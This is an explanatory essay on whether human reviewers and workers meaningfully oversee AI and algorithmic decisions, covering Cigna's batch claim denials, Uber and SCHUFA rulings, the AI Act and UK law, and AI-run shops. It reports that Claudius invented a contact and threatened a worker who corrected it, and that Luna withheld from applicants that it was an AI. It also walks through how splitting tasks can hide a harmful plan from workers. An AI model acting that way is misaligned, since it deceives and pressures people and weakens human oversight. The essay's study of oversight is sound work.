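His cases were real, so a search for their names would have found nothing wrong. Software can easily check whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. Specialised legal research tools don't remove this need. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of answers. AI tools also invent evidence. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined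 a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Courts could ask for evidence of checking in addition to a signature. UNC Law Library reports that one US state now requires filings to include a statement that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A lawyer can sign that statement as carelessly as the brief itself. If courts also required a copy of each cited page with the relevant passage marked, lawyers would find it harder to comply without opening the case, and the opponent and the judge would not have to search for the passage. At three minutes per citation, this would take an hour for a brief with 20 citations. People without lawyers would need free access to the judgments.

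A court could find out whether any of this helps by checking every citation in a random sample of its filings each year, including those nobody has challenged. If 1% of filings contained an invented authority, the court could estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points from a sample of 2,000.

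## People who carry out what an AI decides

The lawyers in *Mata* passed invented cases to a judge, who still had to decide whether to act on them. Other people carry out an AI's decision themselves, by refusing a payment, buying stock or dismissing an employee, so whatever they fail to stop takes effect.

### Denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, employs doctors called medical directors to decide whether claims are medically necessary. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents.

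Cigna's PxDx system uses a list that matches each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. The system automatically approves claims that fit the list and groups the others into batches for denial, which a medical director signs electronically. Former employees said the directors signed without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." which works out to a fifth of a second per claim.

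This program is much simpler than a language model, and Cigna (2025) denied in court that it was an "algorithm". But the doctors would be in the same position if a language model had sorted the claims.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for two months. According to ProPublica's figures, three directors together denied about 264,000 claims in that period.

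One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna sent him a letter, signed by a medical director, saying the test had not been medically necessary.

The director had no realistic chance of catching this mistake. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. More time would not have helped much without the patient's file, because a doctor who sees only the codes can check whether the software applied the list correctly, but not whether the list suits the patient. The directors had the medical training to judge such a case but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

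Signing in batches makes the problem worse. If 5% of the proposed denials are wrong, the chance that a batch of 50 contains at least one wrong denial is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A director who sent back every batch with a mistake in it would send back nearly all of them. To stop only the wrong denials, the director would have to examine the claims one by one, which is the work that batches are meant to save. Cigna also sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so anyone who stopped to investigate would have looked slow.

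Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it on cost grounds. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Muney argued that reviewing each claim by hand would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. In an OPB interview, the presenter also cited Cigna's argument that automation gives medical directors more time for complex reviews.

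Quick approvals help patients, and insurers have good reason not to pay for useless tests. Both are reasons to let a program apply the list, but neither explains what the doctor's signature adds. If the list is good enough to decide a claim, Cigna could deny the claim automatically and tell the patient so. But many states require a doctor to review medical denials, and a signed letter gives the impression that a doctor has reviewed the claim.

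Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would do so after a PxDx denial. Even if wrongly denied patients appealed at four times that rate and always won, 80% of the wrong denials would stand. A second Cigna doctor rejected van Terheyden's first appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor's decision shows that individual attention to a case doesn't guarantee good judgement.

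Cigna could have learned more from the same 100 hours by having doctors review 1,200 randomly chosen denials for five minutes each, with the files open. If 5% of denials were wrong, the sample would have been enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Such a review would not have satisfied a law that requires a doctor to review every denial, but Cigna could have used it to find which items on the list were causing mistakes.

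### What the lawsuit has and hasn't settled

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using the system. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. He held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even provide oversight.

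The word "allegedly" matters because the judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true. He also ruled against them on several points. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He did not let three of the six patients challenge PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that their claims had not been denied through it.

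Cigna disputes the central facts. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. By this account, the directors did review claims, but they answered a narrower question than whether the patient needed the test.

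By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two named patients remained in the case. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients. The court had therefore not yet decided what the directors saw or how long they looked at it. The most useful evidence would be the system's records of when directors opened and signed each batch and how often they removed a claim.

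### Shops run by AI agents

Cigna's doctors handled the last step of a process that other people had designed. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email and web search, can go further and give people instructions. They often have to, because they cannot do physical tasks such as carrying boxes.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early test in which a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. When the fridge needed filling, Claudius sent a request to Andon Labs, the start-up that helped run the experiment, and Andon's staff did the work for a notional hourly fee.

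These workers knew more about the arrangement than Claudius did, including that they were secretly acting as its wholesaler. They could presumably have refused any request, but Anthropic reports no case in which they declined to restock. One of them did correct Claudius when it described a conversation with "Sarah", an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. Claudius then threatened to find someone else to restock. The threat was empty in an experiment, but a worker who needed the money might have hesitated to correct Claudius again.

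In a second phase, which Anthropic (2025) described that December, Claudius still had no means of paying for things itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases people turned down, but it does describe two occasions when staff stopped a bad idea:

- An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. Claudius and a second AI agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
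- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, and that the wage was below California's legal minimum.

In both cases, a bystander who happened to be following the conversation on the company's messaging system made the correction, and the first correction required knowledge of an obscure law. The AI chief executive was a poor substitute. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

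An AI that depends on people is also subject to what those people want, so they do not always act as a restraint. Staff enjoyed talking Claudius into discounts, and one persuaded it that a colleague had won an election to become the real chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control.

### The AI manager that dismissed a worker

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

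RetailWire reports that Luna did not tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that this might confuse them and put off good candidates. It is hard to give meaningful consent to working for a program without knowing that it is one. The staff did learn this later. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that his boss was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

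In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone, possibly the first time an AI boss had done so. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

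These people were in a strong position to review Luna's decision, because they knew the facts, employed the worker and could have said no. They had also raised the question themselves, presumably because they already suspected what the answer should be. Luna may therefore have supplied a reason for a decision they were close to making anyway, which would make this case a weak test of whether people resist an AI's decisions. A recommendation to dismiss a punctual employee would have been a better test.

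Andon Labs' publicity had suggested much less human involvement. In June its co-founder Lukas Petersson claimed that AI agents were running real businesses with no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Yet the company formally employs the shop's staff, guarantees their pay and promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. That seems too harsh, since the account of the firing revealed a real weakness in the AI manager, but the company does benefit from making Luna sound independent.

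Andon Labs has also replaced the model. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the firing, and a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* in December shows it running on Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model may forget its own policies less often and so need fewer of the nudges that brought people into the decision.

### Hiring people by the task

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, advertises people whom AI agents can find, book and pay for physical tasks such as errands and photography. Its sign-up figures show how many people have offered to work, not how many agents have hired someone. Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter who offered his services there, found that the work mostly involved promoting AI start-ups. An agent may post a job only because a person told it to, so a completed job doesn't show that an AI decided anything.

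Freelancers on such a site can turn down a task, and they know that an agent may be hiring them. But they may not know who controls the agent or what the task is for, and they have no colleagues to ask.

| Who carried out the decision | Knew that a program was involved | Could refuse | Known refusals or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's medical directors | Yes | On paper | None reported |
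| Andon Labs staff restocking the office shop | Yes | Yes | One corrected an invented contact |
| Andon Market's attendants | Perhaps not when they applied | Probably, since a human-run company employs them | None reported |
| People hired through RentAHuman | Yes, but perhaps not who was behind it | Yes, by declining the task | No reliable count |

The lack of reported refusals is only weak evidence that people obey the AI. An attendant has little reason to refuse to put candles on a shelf, and a freelancer who ignored a message would probably go unreported.

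### When nobody sees the whole plan

Workers who are free to refuse still need to recognize when there is something to refuse, which is difficult when each of them sees only one part of a plan.

In an invented example, an AI agent manages a community hall with two exits, one at the front and one at the end of a back corridor. A painter needs to get into the storeroom, so the agent asks one worker to move the spare chairs into the corridor. It asks a second worker to lock the front doors once that evening's concert has started, because people without tickets have been wandering in. It asks a third to seat the audience of 200.

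The first worker assumes the audience will leave by the front, the second assumes they will leave by the back, and the third has no reason to check either exit. All three have done what they were asked, for sensible reasons, and 200 people are now in a hall with no usable way out. The agent may have intended no harm and simply dealt with three requests separately.

Even if workers caught every mistake in their own tasks, they would still miss this danger, because it comes from the combination of tasks. Giving each worker a little more of the plan may not help much either. Suppose the agent divides ten tasks at random among five workers, two each, and two of the tasks are dangerous together. The chance that one worker gets both is only 1 in 9. A hall manager who read all ten tasks on one page could spot the problem in a minute.

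Companies have long divided work in this way, and usually some manager knows how the parts fit together. The risk is greater when the full plan exists only inside a program. Claudius's onion contract was easier to stop because people who had no part in carrying it out could see the whole proposal. If an agent had hired a worker only to collect 400 pounds of onions, that worker would have seen nothing illegal.

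Cigna also divided the process between people who compiled the list without seeing the patients and doctors who signed the denials without seeing the files. Each group could believe that the medical judgement had been made elsewhere.

### Does needing people keep an AI in check?

These cases bear on a wider argument about AI safety. An AI system without a body needs people to act on its decisions in the physical world, and those people can refuse, ask questions or call the police. Some people find this reassuring because anyone whose help a harmful plan required could stop it by refusing. The objection is that this is a safeguard only if people understand what they are helping with and can refuse without serious consequences for themselves.

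Both positions can be right, depending on how the work is organised. Suppose three people could help with a harmful plan, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of recognising the harm and refusing.

- If the plan needs all three and each sees the whole of it, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.
- If any one of them can do the job, the plan fails only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is (1/3)³, or about 4%.
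- If each sees only a harmless-looking part, nobody has a reason to refuse, and the chance is close to zero.

The number of people involved is the same in each case. The 70% figure is also optimistic, because people who hear the same persuasive explanation may all make the same mistake. A refusal does more good if the person also reports the task to someone who can stop it, because that person can stop it even if another worker would have accepted it.

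In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from individual plans to economies, cultures and states, which they argue have served human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. A business that mistreats its workers may lose them, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions would have less need to keep people content. Voting and consumer choice could weaken at the same time, because power in the economy, politics or culture can be used to influence the other two. People might permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

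Kulveit and colleagues therefore agree that dependence on people is a safeguard, but they expect that dependence to disappear. Petersson similarly told Fortune's audience that the danger to established companies would come from competitors with "basically" no humans, and guessed that AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years. His timetable deserves some scepticism, because he sells this kind of technology and admitted that the shop and the café were messier to run than a vending machine.

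A serious objection is that people's influence doesn't rest only on their work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote, own property and have legal rights that governments mostly respect. If AI systems reliably did what their owners and users wanted, people might also use them to defend their interests better than they can now. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their example can't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed. Who owns the AI systems also matters, since someone with no property and no work to withhold would have to rely on votes and rights alone.

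The Cigna case suggests that people can lose this kind of influence before anyone replaces them. The company still needed doctors to sign its denials, but if the reported figures are right, signing 300,000 of them took only 100 hours of the doctors' time. A doctor who resigned in protest would have taken away very little labour, and another could have taken over the signing, so the signature requirement did not give doctors much bargaining power.

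Andon Market's attendants have more protection because of employment law and the company's choice to guarantee their pay, not because Luna needs someone to fill the shelves. The company can afford that guarantee in an experiment with a handful of staff, and by August the shop had still not made a profit. A business that had to compete on price would have more reason to let the AI's judgement stand.

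## What the law counts as human involvement

The California judge who doubted that Cigna's doctors could provide any oversight in 1.2 seconds was interpreting the wording of particular insurance plans. The European Union has a general rule in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, the article has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

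Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban, so companies and public bodies must comply whether or not anyone objects. They may let a program decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then they must provide safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

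Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". To prevent this, European data protection authorities issued guidance in early 2018 that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a program's profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

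This comes close to distinguishing a relay from a reviewer. Authority is roughly what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, while competence and access to the data are parts of what they call epistemic access. But the rule covers only serious decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. It usually wouldn't cover a support agent who reads out a program's wrong answer about a returns policy.

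### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

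If that were enough, a company could avoid Article 22 by selling its output to someone else to act on. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the argument. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

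The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The judges therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacks the information. As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

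In Goffman's terms, the court focused on the author rather than the animator. It did not examine what the bank's staff did with the score, and "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. Two banks might each refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Staff at one might study every file and usually agree with the score, while staff at the other never open a file and make 20 exceptions for friends of the manager. Both banks have the same refusal rate, so the SCHUFA test is a poor way to judge reviewers. But it suits the court's purpose, because a rejected applicant at either bank needs SCHUFA to explain the score.

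### Two employees in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human intermediaries in a case about four Uber drivers. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, the messages to three of the drivers did not specify what they had done wrong. The drivers argued that a program had in effect dismissed them.

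Uber replied that its software only issued alerts, which a specialised team then investigated. It said that internal protocols required the team to consider other facts too, and that two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that a lower court had accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

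In April 2023 the appeal court reversed that finding, according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. The judges found that Uber had not explained how the employees, who worked in Kraków, influenced the outcome. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the group that backed the drivers, quotes the court as finding that Uber had also not made the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and then made its decision based on the conversation.

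The court concluded that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had therefore broken Article 22 in three drivers' cases and had to give them information about how the automated decisions worked. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible.

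The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same procedure because the lower court accepted a description of it, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure made a difference. The appeal court's approach is better for distinguishing people who review an AI's output from people who only relay it. However, the ruling establishes only that Uber failed to prove its employees had exercised judgement, so it remains possible that some did.

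How much protection comes from requiring two people to agree depends on whether they judge separately. Suppose each would spot a third of false accusations. If they work independently, both miss a false accusation in 2/3 × 2/3 of cases, or about 44%. If the second person simply agrees with the first, they miss 67%, and if both approve whatever the software flags, they miss all of them.

Figures on how often the team cleared drivers would have helped the court, especially alongside an estimate of how often the software was wrong. If 30 of every 100 fraud alerts were false and the team cleared only two of those 100 drivers, it caught at most two of the 30 false alerts, or about 7%. A company could estimate the number of false alerts by having experienced investigators look into a random sample of alerts from scratch.

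The interview is weaker evidence than the court's reasoning suggests. It gave the driver a chance to supply facts that the software lacked, such as a road closure that explained a detour. But an interviewer can read questions from a script and close the account whatever the driver says. A better test would be whether anything the driver said could have changed the result.

### When adding a person removes a right

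When a decision counts as having human involvement, the people it affects can have fewer rights. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an algorithm's logic only if the algorithm made the decision alone. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally takes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated.

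His objection is strong because a reviewer who relies on a fraud score may not know how the software calculated it, and the driver has just as much reason to want an explanation as if no reviewer had been involved. The SCHUFA judgment later partly addressed this problem by treating some scores as decisions. Metikoš also pointed out that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained no right to an explanation for the people affected. The final Act includes one for many high-risk systems, even if a person makes the decision.

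A company can be fined heavily for making decisions about people with no human involved. In August 2026, CNIL, the French regulator, announced in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL had received the original complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention".

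Uber disputes this, saying that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. In October 2023, following the Amsterdam ruling, a court ordered Uber to pay a comparatively small penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

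Fines of this size give a company a strong reason to put a person in the loop, and someone who only relays the AI's output costs less than someone who reviews it. If regulators accepted a job title or a description of the procedure as proof of human involvement, the fines could lead companies to appoint many more symbolic reviewers.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 determines whether a person was really involved in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, managing workers and deciding who gets public benefits. The system and its instructions must enable overseers, as far as appropriate, to:

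- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. They can do less to ensure that overseers have fitting intentions, because no interface can make an overseer care about the applicant.

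Article 14's provision on automation bias is also modest. It concerns awareness of the bias, which is not the same as resisting it, and the laboratory evidence on warnings is mixed. A developer could presumably comply with a training slide that few overseers remember after dozens of cases. A more careful developer could have the system hide its recommendation until the overseer has recorded an opinion. The Act does not require this, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

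Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in areas such as policing and border control. Requiring separate verification addresses the weakness of Uber's two signatures, at least on paper.

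None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

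Until then, rejected applicants and dismissed drivers in the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those changes were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since relaxed the one on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

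The definition puts the European guidance's central idea into the statute. But the Act lifts the general ban on solely automated decisions, except for those based on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An organisation that lets a program decide must instead tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

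In 2023, Worker Info Exchange warned that similar changes in an earlier bill would strip workers of the protection the Uber drivers had just won. The warning was partly right, because a British company may now be able to let software dismiss a driver, as long as it offers these safeguards and complies with the rest of the law. The driver would then depend on whoever handles the complaint.

Moving human review to after the decision has practical advantages. Suppose a lender's program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take about 167 hours. If 100 people complain, including 25 of those wrongly refused, reviewing only the complaints would take about 17 hours. Reviewers would also have the applicants' accounts of what went wrong, and might pay more attention to 100 disputed cases than to 1,000 routine ones. But even perfect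 reviewers could correct only 25 of the 50 mistakes. People who don't understand the decision, or are too busy or discouraged to contest it, would get no review.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in AI guidance first published in 2020 that reviewers must take an active part, weigh up and interpret the program's recommendation, and consider other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the program and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. This test is more useful than the rate of agreement alone, because reviewers of a good system should usually agree with it. An organisation would have to keep evidence of the reviewers' reasoning, but that evidence may be weak, since a hurried reviewer can paste the same sentence into every file.

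On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries haven't settled on a text, so the compact has no agreed definition of control. Without one, a government could claim to keep its promise by having an official sign whatever a program recommends.

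### Rules that assume people can oversee

Better definitions may not help if people can't do what the rules expect of them. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a program alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can perform the oversight they require.

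According to Green, this makes the policies worse than ineffective. A public body that might have had to abandon a flawed or unfair algorithm can instead promise that an official will have the final say. The promise makes the algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it, and lets both the public body and the company that sold the algorithm avoid accountability. Green also pointed out in the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and little time (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025).

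When something goes wrong, the official is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who had little control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made it seem closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators acted on this and then took much of the blame. They had the authority to act but, because of the panel, lacked the knowledge to act correctly.

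Not everyone who takes the blame for a machine's mistake is in a moral crumple zone. A lawyer who could have checked a brief's citations but filed it without doing so largely deserves the blame. An official who must approve a case every 30 seconds, without seeing the file, has little chance of catching a mistake. Laws that hold the nearest person responsible should therefore consider how much that person could have known and done.

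Defenders of oversight rules can reasonably reply that the Amsterdam drivers won because Article 22 existed, and that the court held Uber responsible, not its employees in Kraków. The AI Act also places its main duties on developers and the organisations that use their systems. Even a weak reviewer may be worth having, since the doctors who caught about a third of the planted errors in AI drafts still did better than someone who only relayed the drafts would have. A human reviewer can also listen to an explanation that didn't fit on the form, which many applicants would value even if it rarely changed the result.

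These replies show that oversight rules can do some good, but they don't answer Green's main objection. A catch rate of one third may be better than nothing if an organisation was going to use the program anyway, but it is a poor result if the promise of oversight persuaded people to accept a program they would otherwise have rejected. Green's survey of policies can't show which case is more common.

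### Requiring proof

Green proposes that before public bodies use an algorithm, they should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have to review and approve these justifications through a democratic process. He calls this institutional oversight because it would shift responsibility from the individual official to the institution that adopts the system.

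A trial with planted errors, like the one with the 20 doctors, could provide evidence about oversight. Suppose the law required officials to catch more than half of the errors. With 100 planted errors, they would have to catch at least 59 to give reasonable assurance that they met this standard, because officials whose true catch rate was 50% would catch that many less than 5% of the time. The trial would also have to count wrongful rejections and include officials working without the program.

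Such a requirement would have drawbacks. A small town might have too few cases or experts to run its own trial, though several towns that used the same program could share one. Officials may also be more careful in a trial than in their everyday work, so one good result should not be enough to approve a system for years.

A more serious objection is that the requirement could keep a worse system in place. Officials who decide without a program also make mistakes, and they usually don't have to prove their accuracy first. Suppose officials alone wrongly refuse benefits to 60 people in 1,000, and a program with a mediocre reviewer would wrongly refuse 30. Delaying the program for a year to gather evidence would then harm people too. The trial should therefore test whether people would be better off than they are now, not whether the oversight is perfect. Public approval would still matter,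 because even a smaller number of errors could be unfairly distributed.

Green's proposal concerns governments. Lenders and companies like Uber wouldn't face a public vote on how they handle decisions, but a regulator could require the same kind of evidence from them. The Amsterdam court moved toward this when it refused to accept Uber's procedure on trust.

### A clerk who reads out a refusal

A case resembling an echoborg makes the differences between these rules clearer. A woman applies for a bank loan. The clerk types in her details, a credit agency's score appears, and the bank's software displays "declined" with a short explanation. The clerk reads the explanation aloud in a sympathetic voice but cannot change the result.

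| Rule | How it would apply |
|---|---|
| European guidance on Article 22 | The clerk has no authority to change the decision, so it is solely automated unless someone else reviewed it. |
| SCHUFA judgment | If the bank draws strongly on the agency's score, the score is itself a decision, whatever the clerk does. |
| Amsterdam ruling | The bank would need evidence of what its staff contributed, and reading aloud is not enough. |
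| UK law since February 2026 | The bank may generally use the program alone, but must tell the woman about the decision and provide human intervention if she asks. |
| AI Act from December 2027 | Someone competent must be able to oversee the system, but it need not be the clerk. |

The conversation might be the hardest part for a court. The Uber driver who was given an interview lost the case, and the woman has also spoken to an employee about her application. The bank could present this as human involvement, particularly if the clerk had asked her a few questions from the screen. A court should therefore find out whether her answers could have affected the decision. If the software had already refused her, or the clerk had nowhere to record an answer the software wasn't designed to accept, the conversation served only to tell her the result.

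The clerk's presence could also keep the case from reaching a court. Few people who met an echoborg without being told about it suspected that a computer was involved, and the woman may likewise assume that the clerk, or a manager in a back office, considered her application. She would then see no reason to ask for human intervention. The GDPR requires the bank to inform her about automated decision-making, but she could easily miss a paragraph in a privacy notice. The clerk should tell her directly that a program made the decision and that she can ask a person to review it.

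That person must be able to do more than repeat the refusal. Suppose the woman explains that the score reflects a debt she has already repaid, and the clerk passes her proof to a loan officer who can approve the application. If the officer examines the proof and reconsiders the loan, a person has reviewed the decision, even if the answer is still no. Just rerunning the program and sending the clerk the same paragraph would not count as a review, because the officer would only be relaying the program's answer, as the clerk did.
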